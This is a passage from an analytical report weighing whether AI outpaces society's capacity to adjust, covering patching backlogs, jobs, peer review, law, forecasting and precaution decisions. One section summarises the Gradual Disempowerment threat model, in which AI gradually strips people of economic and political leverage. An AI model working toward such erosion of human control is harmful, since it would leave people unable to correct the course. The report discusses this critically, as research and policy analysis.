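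Defensive capacity is growing too. The maintainers of Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn. A project at the software company Red Hat had fixed 400 open-source flaws by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). The British government is putting £70 million into a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses across the economy and £60 million into the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. The NCSC thinks defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own the systems and can change them. But one of its technology chiefs, David Chismon, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

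The crossing has therefore been measured for sorting and repairing known flaws, and it came before this year's models. Whether a break will follow is an open question. So far the crossing has led to a growing backlog and more attacks, which is serious, but attackers still have no interest in most of the backlog.

### Viruses, vaccines and patches

Chan and colleagues give a general reason why AI might favour threats over countermeasures. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, shipped and given to people one at a time.

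Suppose a threat needs only ten months of design, while a countermeasure needs ten months of design and twelve months of production and delivery. If AI makes design ten times faster, the threat is ready in one month instead of ten, and the countermeasure in thirteen instead of twenty-two. AI has sped up the threat tenfold but the countermeasure only about 1.7 times. Even if design took no time, the countermeasure would still take twelve months.

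The order of discoveries also matters. Chan and colleagues worry that AI capable in biology could arrive before safeguards against its misuse. That danger would exist even if capabilities and safeguards advanced at the same pace from then on.

They expect computer security to be more balanced, because attack and defence are both largely digital and could move at the speed of AI. The patching data suggest it is less balanced. In a 2025 competition that Atkinson describes, AI systems found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. AI can therefore write many of the patches, but engineers still have to test that a patch breaks nothing else, choose when to install it and find every affected machine. These steps look more like delivering a vaccine than designing one. The balance will depend on how much of that work people are willing to hand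 to AI.

The argument also has limits in biology, because turning a computer design into a dangerous virus requires laboratory work that AI can't speed up much. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that experiments and supply chains could slow new technology in general. The asymmetry is a good reason to expect trouble in areas where the threat needs little physical work and the defence needs a lot, but nobody has measured how many such areas there are.

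### Jobs

For work, the inflow is the number of people whose jobs AI removes each year, and the capacity is the number who find comparable work within, say, two years. As with Chinese imports, a national total can look good while particular groups do badly.

The best-known evidence of harm comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. They compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump at technology companies can't easily explain the result. But the timing casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because the fall began when few employers were using chatbots for much and interest rates were rising steeply.

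*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots were widely used, but earnings and hours hadn't changed, and the data ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab also found in 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only a little faster than in earlier periods of new technology.

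These findings can all be true, because an occupation can shrink without anyone being dismissed. Suppose it has 100,000 workers, 15,000 of whom leave in an ordinary year, and AI removes the need for 5,000 jobs a year. Employers can hire 10,000 people instead of 15,000. Existing workers keep their jobs and pay, and unemployment may barely move, but a newcomer's chance of being hired falls by a third. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring in the American labour market in this way.

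The three studies also predate the AI agents that companies now use, and the latest monthly figures are inconclusive. Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) reports that the American economy added 165,000 jobs in October 2026. About 70,000 of them were in professional and business services, which include many of the exposed office jobs. One month is weak evidence, but growth like this would be unlikely during a mass loss of office work.

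Call centres are a sharper test, because chatbots answer customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after fifteen years without a year-on-year fall. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to rise along with other office work, but since ChatGPT's launch they have stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing, so a general downturn is an unlikely cause.

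A fall of 5.3% since the end of 2023 is about 2% a year. Retirement alone would shrink a trade with forty-year careers faster than that, so employers could have made the whole reduction by hiring less, as in the example above. The people most affected may be those who would have started in a call centre and now have to find another way into office work. Revelio Labs notes that in poorer countries such jobs have been an important first step for women and young people.

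Revelio Labs also followed the people in middle-income countries who left for other jobs. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, software or data work, where median pay was 7 to 13% higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. To show that AI has reduced the capacity to absorb these workers, someone would have to compare these shares with those from before 2023.

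Other reports contradict part of this account. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* describes overseas call-centre employment as still growing fast, and quotes the economist Torsten Slok's view that AI is fuelling the industry's expansion. Cheaper service may lead companies to offer more of it. But cheap yarn also created work for handloom weavers before their trade collapsed, so growth now doesn't rule out a collapse later.

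So far, the evidence doesn't support the claim that AI is changing national labour markets faster than they can adjust. It is plausible that AI is changing work faster than call-centre workers and young people entering exposed occupations can adjust. For both groups, the evidence that jobs have been lost is stronger than the evidence that AI caused the losses or that the people affected can't recover.

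### Checking what AI produces

With AI, people can produce a scientific paper, a proof or a report of a software flaw with little effort, but someone still has to check whether it is right.

The flaw reports are the best-measured case. In May 2026, the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices, received five "confirmed" findings from Anthropic's Mythos model. After hours of checking, they concluded that only one was a real flaw, and it was minor. VulnCheck says that of 34 later reports, curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to decide on nine. If each of the 25 decided reports took three hours, the maintainers spent more than twelve hours on each flaw they confirmed.

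Curl responded by discouraging reports. It ended its cash rewards in January, and since 26 October it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public. HackerOne, which runs reward programmes, also paused new submissions to one of them. Such limits bring the number of incoming reports back within capacity, but they keep out good reports as well as bad ones.

Senders can do more of the checking themselves. Cornelißen's own project reproduces every flaw before reporting it. It has sent 120 reports to 15 software projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. It has sent so few because each report also took someone's time. Anthropic likewise says human review limits its rate.

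Academic publishing was under strain before chatbots. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson et al., 2024) found that the number of articles indexed each year grew by about 47% between 2016 and 2022, much faster than the number of working scientists. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 9,500 submissions in 2020 and 21,600 in 2025, when it had about 20,500 reviewers. If each paper needs four reviews, each reviewer in 2025 had to write a little over four on average, which is tiring but possible.

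Conferences have kept going because more authors also meant more reviewers, and many conferences now require authors to review. This works as long as the growth in submissions comes from more people doing research. If AI lets each author write twice as many papers, submissions double but the number of reviewers stays the same. A conference can then limit papers per author, ask for more reviews from each person or let AI do some of the reviewing.

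Reviewers are already choosing the last of these, often without permission. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference. Such reviews save time, but they add capacity only if they catch mistakes. A randomised trial at ICLR 2025 tested a more modest use, in which an AI system suggested how reviewers could make their comments clearer and more specific. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. This shows that AI can improve a human review, but it is little evidence of whether AI could replace one.

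Computers can check mathematical proofs without relying on a reader's judgement. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a project to write out the whole argument in a language that a computer can check line by line. The project took more than a decade and finished in 2014. AI has made this kind of work much faster. In 2025 an AI system called Gauss took three weeks to translate a proof of the strong prime number theorem into such a language. Human experts had spent well over a year on the same task without finishing.

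A computer-checked proof is correct whoever or whatever wrote it, so here the same technology increases both the inflow of proofs and the capacity to check them. People still have to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one the author claims to have proved, and decide whether the theorem is worth reading. Machine checking does not increase the capacity to judge which theorems are worth reading, and that capacity may become scarcer than the capacity to check proofs.

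Measurements show that the amount of work to be checked has exceeded the capacity to check it at curl and in some reward programmes. The same is plausible for journals and conferences. The claim that checking can't keep up seems wrong for the correctness of formalised mathematics.

### Law and the pacing problem

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than the law can follow. The writer Larry Downes's version resembles Malthus's ratios, with technology growing exponentially and legal systems changing only incrementally. Like Malthus, Downes assumed the two kinds of growth, and his conclusion follows from that assumption.

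In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say how. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Faster law therefore isn't always better, because an early law may target the wrong thing.

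The European Union's AI Act illustrates both halves of the dilemma. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, with duties that depended mainly on what a system was for, such as sorting job applications. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later and could be used for many purposes, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The table shows how long the Act and two other laws took.

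| Rule | Proposed | Applies from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | 7 years 3 months |
| EU amendment that postponed these duties | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
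| California's safety law for the most advanced models (SB 53) | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |

The slowest duties will take about seven years to arrive, but the amendment that delayed them took only eight months, so parliament is not always slow. Much of the seven years went into negotiation, a deliberate transition period and waiting for technical standards that companies needed to comply. California's figure of one year also understates the time needed, because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. How long a law takes depends heavily on how far people agree.

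These delays don't show that AI is outrunning society's capacity to adjust, because they measure only how long institutions take to respond. Seven years can't be compared directly with the few months in which the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles, because the two figures measure different things. A more capable system doesn't automatically create more work for a legislature. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether the swindler uses a letter or a cloned voice. The inflow to measure is the number of serious new harms each year that existing law doesn't cover, and the capacity is the number that legislatures, regulators and courts can deal with in a year, but nobody counts either.

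It is therefore plausible that AI will change faster than law can adapt, but this has not been measured. It would become much more likely if AI progress sped up sharply. Chan and colleagues argue that ordinary policymaking would then be too slow, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them when evidence appears. This shortens the lead time but faces Collingridge's first difficulty, because governments would have to decide now which evidence should activate which measure.

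### Slow adoption as a defence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will have more time to adjust than the pace of AI research suggests. They separate inventing a method from building products that use it, adopting those products, and reorganising work around them. Each step has its own speed, and most of the economic effect comes only with the last. In their example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt their factories around the flow of work.

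The Danish study fits this account well, because people adopted chatbots quickly while their pay and hours stayed the same. The slow decline of call centres fits it too. In hospitals, aviation and other areas where mistakes can kill people, testing and regulation slow adoption further.

Attackers remain the exception because they don't need anyone's agreement to adopt AI. In security, the same habits that spread job losses over many years also leave old flaws unfixed on a hospital's computers and delay the tools that would find them. Slow adoption can therefore protect people from harm caused by using AI, but not from harm caused by failing to defend against someone else's use of it.

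Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, compare AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which also systematically reorganise how people deal with one another. In their view, a language model connects its users with the many people who wrote the text it learned from, much as a market connects buyers with sellers they never meet. They write that the real "Singularity", the transforming change that science fiction places in the future, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and they see AI as another stage of that long and messy process.

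The comparison is a useful warning against expecting one sudden break, but it is weaker as reassurance. People did build institutions that could manage industrial capitalism, such as factory inspection and trade unions, but this took generations, and the handloom weavers didn't live to benefit. Farrell and Shalizi don't claim otherwise. They say that nobody can predict AI's consequences and that researchers should study them as they happen. Their view also depends on AI remaining a tool for connecting people. They call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and if they are wrong, markets and bureaucracies are a poor comparison for AI.

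### Lasting harm at a slow pace

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) disputes the assumption, made throughout this report so far, that a slower pace would be safer. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they couldn't run without people. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to offer people something in return. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each company and government has a reason to rely on people a little less, and people lose some of their bargaining power.

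This process can happen without any single step being a disaster or any AI system seizing power, and its parts can reinforce one another. Companies that depend less on workers gain money to influence laws, and a government that collects most of its revenue from those companies has less reason to resist them. People might keep their votes, but those votes could matter less. By the time most people objected, they might lack the economic or political power to reverse the process.

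This claim concerns a level threshold, so a slower pace would help only if people used the extra time to secure their power by other means. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as protective, would also make each step harder to notice.

There are good objections. Children and retired people receive a great deal from societies that don't need their work, because others care about them and the law protects them. Voters could tax AI companies and share the income while they still have the power to. Nobody has proposed a figure for the share of human work below which institutions would stop responding, so the threshold is as hard to locate as the Atlantic circulation's. The supporting evidence is mostly analogy, for instance to states that live on oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

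Present data don't support a crossing of this kind, since people still do most of the work and pay most of the taxes. But the claim can be tested. Governments already publish the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of public revenue that comes from taxing their pay. If both shares fell for years while AI spread, and public services for ordinary people got worse where those shares fell most, that would be the first real evidence for the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues propose.

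## Turn the checks into a probability and a decision

Hospitals, companies and governments have to decide how much to spend on preparing for a danger long before anyone can tell whether the warning is right. To decide, they need at least a rough probability that it is.

Suppose someone claims that by the end of 2036, AI-assisted attacks will outrun a national hospital service's capacity to repair its computers, and a whole region's hospitals will shut down together, with grave and lasting harm. Two analysts go through the checks and give each premise a probability, assuming the premises above it are true. All figures for this service are illustrative.

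| Premise | Calmer analyst | More worried analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks grow past what the service can handle today | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Its defences don't grow enough to keep up | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A threshold exists at which hospitals fail together | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| The failure does grave and lasting harm | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| All four (multiplied) | 4% | 18% |

The analysts differ by at most 0.2 on any premise, yet one total is more than four times the other. Disagreement about harm contributes most to the gap, and disagreement about growth least. Even if the calmer analyst became certain that attacks would grow that much, their total would rise only from 4% to 6%.

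The fifth premise, that past success doesn't carry over, affects how much weight to give the past record. Suppose 2% of closely similar warnings came true. If the more worried analyst can't say why this case is different, they might give the record three-quarters of the weight and the 18% one-quarter, which yields 6%. If they have good reason to think the old defences no longer work, they might reverse the weights and get 14%. But an analyst who has already used the record to estimate how fast defences grow should give it less weight here, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

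### How the multiplication goes wrong

People often estimate each premise as if the others had no bearing on it. Suppose attacks do grow, and the service is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, each of the other three premises has a 20% chance, and if it is badly run, each has an 80% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance by itself, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if defences have fallen behind, the service is probably badly run, which makes the remaining premises more likely and raises the chance that all three hold to 26%. Links between premises can also lower the combined probability, for example if a rise in attacks makes hospitals spend more on defence.

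Someone can also make almost any claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance have only an 11% chance of all happening. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. The original 2% may have been reasonable, as Arbital accepts. Silver's mistake was probably in the odds he gave the later stages, since a candidate who has already passed four is stronger than he first seemed.

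Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics, and it helps two people find out where they disagree. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Arbital quotes, calls it "a doomed methodology" and advises against ever using it, which seems too strong. The danger is in the inputs, because people are reluctant to give any step a 95% chance. One safeguard is to estimate the whole claim before splitting it up, and to look for the reason if the two answers are far apart. Another is to imagine that the early premises have already come true. For example, the calmer analyst could consider whether grave harm would still have only a 30% chance if attackers had shut down every hospital in a region.

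The total also covers only one route to the harm. A faulty software update could shut down the same hospitals without any attack. If that has an independent 5% chance, the calmer analyst's total rises from 4% to about 9%. The 4% is the right figure for judging the claim about attacks, but someone deciding whether to keep paper records needs the 9%. Adding routes can also mislead, because a long enough list makes disaster look almost certain if we treat the routes as independent.

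Finally, great uncertainty isn't a reason for calm, though people sometimes treat it as one. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of arguing that we should go ahead with AI because nobody can foresee its effects. Alexander replies that if a hundred-mile-long alien starship approached Earth, we wouldn't know what to expect, but we shouldn't conclude that it was safe. He would give a 50% chance to a statement we know nothing about. That rule gives 50% if we apply it to the hospital claim as a whole, but 6% if we apply it to each of the four premises and multiply, so ignorance alone doesn't support any particular number. Cowen's better point is that disasters are easier to describe than the many ways things might hold together, so a long discussion tends to make people more pessimistic.

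### How far ahead can people forecast?

One analyst gave the hospitals a 96% chance of still running in 2036 and the other gave them 82%, so if they are still running then, that will hardly show which analyst was right. Researchers need many forecasts with known results to judge forecasters. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked for past forecasts of ten years or more, but many were too imprecise to score.

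One of the few good tests comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes in national borders. The score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

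| Years ahead | Weapons, specialists | Weapons, others | Weapons, base rate | Borders, specialists and others | Borders, base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The base-rate columns show the score for always forecasting the actual frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. Errors more than doubled between 5 and 25 years, but even the longest forecasts beat the base rate. Specialist knowledge improved forecasts about weapons but not about borders. The groups were small (13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, so AI is probably harder to forecast.

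They also found that people tend not to raise their estimates enough for longer periods. A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century. The more worried analyst's 18% over ten years is about 2% a year, which would add up to 33% over twenty years.

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly been too cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a tournament held in 2022. On four tests of AI ability, specialists had given an average chance of 25% to the results that AI systems achieved. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on other subjects, had given 10%. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Individuals did no better than a simple rule that the current trend would continue. People who did well on these questions shared no particular view about the dangers by 2100, so we can't use a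 good short-term record to decide whose long-term fears to trust.

Following the trend is also risky, as von Foerster's formula showed. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested 28 language models and found that the more capable ones forecast better over the shortest period but worse over the longest. Their high estimates followed the trend upwards and were far too high when it broke.

Impatience may also distort forecasts, because a forecaster who wants points soon has a reason to favour outcomes that would settle the question early. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found slight distortions of this kind on the forecasting site Metaculus and predicts larger ones over longer periods, though most long-term questions there are still unsettled. Such distortions would make people overestimate risks and expect new technology too early.

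*On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) explains mathematically why the base rate matters more at long range. When today's information reveals little about a distant date, even the best possible forecast is barely more accurate than the base rate. The base rate should therefore usually get more weight for a claim about 2060 than for one about 2028, unless there is good reason to think the system has changed.

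### When a precaution pays

A 4% chance is low enough to doubt the claim and may still be high enough to justify preparing for it. A precaution pays when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* the loss, *s* the share of the loss that the precaution prevents, and *C* its cost.

Suppose a regional shutdown would cost £10 billion, and offline copies of patient records would prevent half of that loss. If the probability of a shutdown is 4%, the copies are worth 0.04 × £10 billion × 0.5, or £200 million. If they cost £50 million, the service should buy them. They would be worth buying at any probability above 1%, so the two analysts don't have to settle their disagreement first.

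A £500 million rebuild of the computer network is a harder decision. The offline copies have already reduced the possible loss to £5 billion. If the rebuild would prevent half of what remains, it pays only at a probability above 20%, so neither analyst should approve it yet. If they ignored the offline copies and assumed the rebuild would prevent half the original loss, the threshold would be 10%, and the more worried analyst would wrongly approve it.

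The rule is less helpful when the feared loss is human extinction, because *L* is then so large that almost any precaution seems worthwhile, however small *p* is. The decision then depends on whether the precaution would work and whether it would create other dangers. People have often studied both questions much less than the danger itself.

### When the precaution does harm

Any harm a precaution does to people belongs in *C*, and they suffer it even if the warning was false. India's sterilisation campaign of 1976–77, described earlier, is a terrible example. Singh and Vincent (2024) report in *Male Sterilization and Persistence of Violence* that about 2,000 men died from botched operations. In *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, Singh and Vincent (2026) put the campaign's total at 8.3 million sterilisations, with about four times as many vasectomies as the year before.

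They compared districts where sterilisations rose most with other districts, before and after the campaign, and found no evidence that coercion reduced births. In the high-coercion districts, murders rose by 17% and reported rapes by 33% relative to the others, and the effects lasted for decades. The figures are uncertain because officials didn't choose the districts at random and some of the rise in reported rapes may reflect more reporting.

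The decision rule would not necessarily have stopped the campaign. Even if each operation had prevented one birth, India would have had only about 1% fewer people to feed in 1981. But an official who saw a 50% chance of a famine killing ten million people, and assumed that 1% fewer people meant 1% fewer deaths, would have calculated 50,000 lives saved against 2,000 lost. That calculation leaves out the millions of men who had surgery under threat, and the assumed benefit seems never to have occurred. When the feared loss is enormous, assuming even a tiny reduction in it can appear to justify almost any measure. Planners therefore need evidence that a measure works, and there should be limits on what a state may do to people, however large the calculated benefit.

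They also need to compare a harsh measure with a milder one. According to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015), births per woman in China fell from almost six around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade, before the one-child policy began in 1980. The government used coercion in the 1970s to enforce limits of two or three children, so force did reduce births. The stricter policy had little further effect at first. Fertility fluctuated for most of the 1980s, although doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations in 1983.

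Officials later said the policy had prevented 400 million births. The original estimate extended a straight line from the birth rates of 1950 to 1970, which gave 28 births per 1,000 people in 1998. In 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory programmes, the average in 1998 was 22.

The false alarm influenced the one-child policy. *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) describes how Song Jian, a leading missile scientist, adapted the Club of Rome's work into a scientific case for it. Warnings about population also encouraged a better precaution, voluntary contraception, which was worth providing even though the predicted famines never came. Dorling credits *The Population Bomb* with helping to make contraception and abortion more widely available, which improved women's health.

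### When to start

Suppose the network rebuild would take five years to decide on and finish. With the inflow and capacity from the earlier worked example, and capacity growing by 3% a year, inflow would overtake capacity in 6.2 years. To finish in time, work must start within 1.2 years. Inflow would still be only 72% of capacity at that deadline, so managers would have to act while everything still looked fine.

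An error in the growth rate shifts this deadline by as much as it shifts the crossing. If the inflow grows by 12% a year instead of 10%, the crossing is 4.8 years away, and a five-year project started now would finish too late. If it grows by 8%, managers can wait about three and a half years before starting the project.

Doing the cheap, slow parts first often helps. If design and approvals take two of the five years, the service can do them now and wait until 3.2 years from now to start the expensive construction. By then it will know more about the growth rate, and if attacks have levelled off, it will have wasted only the cost of the plans.

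### What would change your mind?

The analysts should also choose signs to watch and write down in advance how each would change their estimates. The more worried analyst might write this:

| Sign, checked every year | Premise affected | If it appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff repair fewer than half of serious flaws within four weeks | Defences don't keep up, now 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
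| One attack shuts several hospitals at once | Hospitals fail together, now 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| In a drill, staff can't treat patients safely from offline records | Grave and lasting harm, now 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

If only the first sign appears and the analyst keeps the probabilities of the other premises the same, the total rises from 18% to 24%. That is above the 20% at which the rebuild is worth its cost, so the service should order it. If the sign doesn't appear, the total falls to 15%. If seeing a sign would raise the estimate, not seeing it must lower the estimate, so someone who would become more worried either way isn't testing the claim.

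A sign also has to appear early enough to be useful. If the rebuild must start in 1.2 years, only the first yearly check comes before the deadline. A count of hospitals already shut down might be very accurate, but it would come too late to justify a five-year project.

Even people who study forecasting rarely write such tables. Tetlock and colleagues complain that neither believers nor sceptics about long-range forecasts have stated what results would change their minds. They propose that the two sides agree on questions beforehand and bet their reputations on the answers. Asking the same people the same question again also helps, because it shows how far their forecasts have moved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that forecast in the summer of 2025 how AI would affect society by 2040, and has since answered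 the question again.
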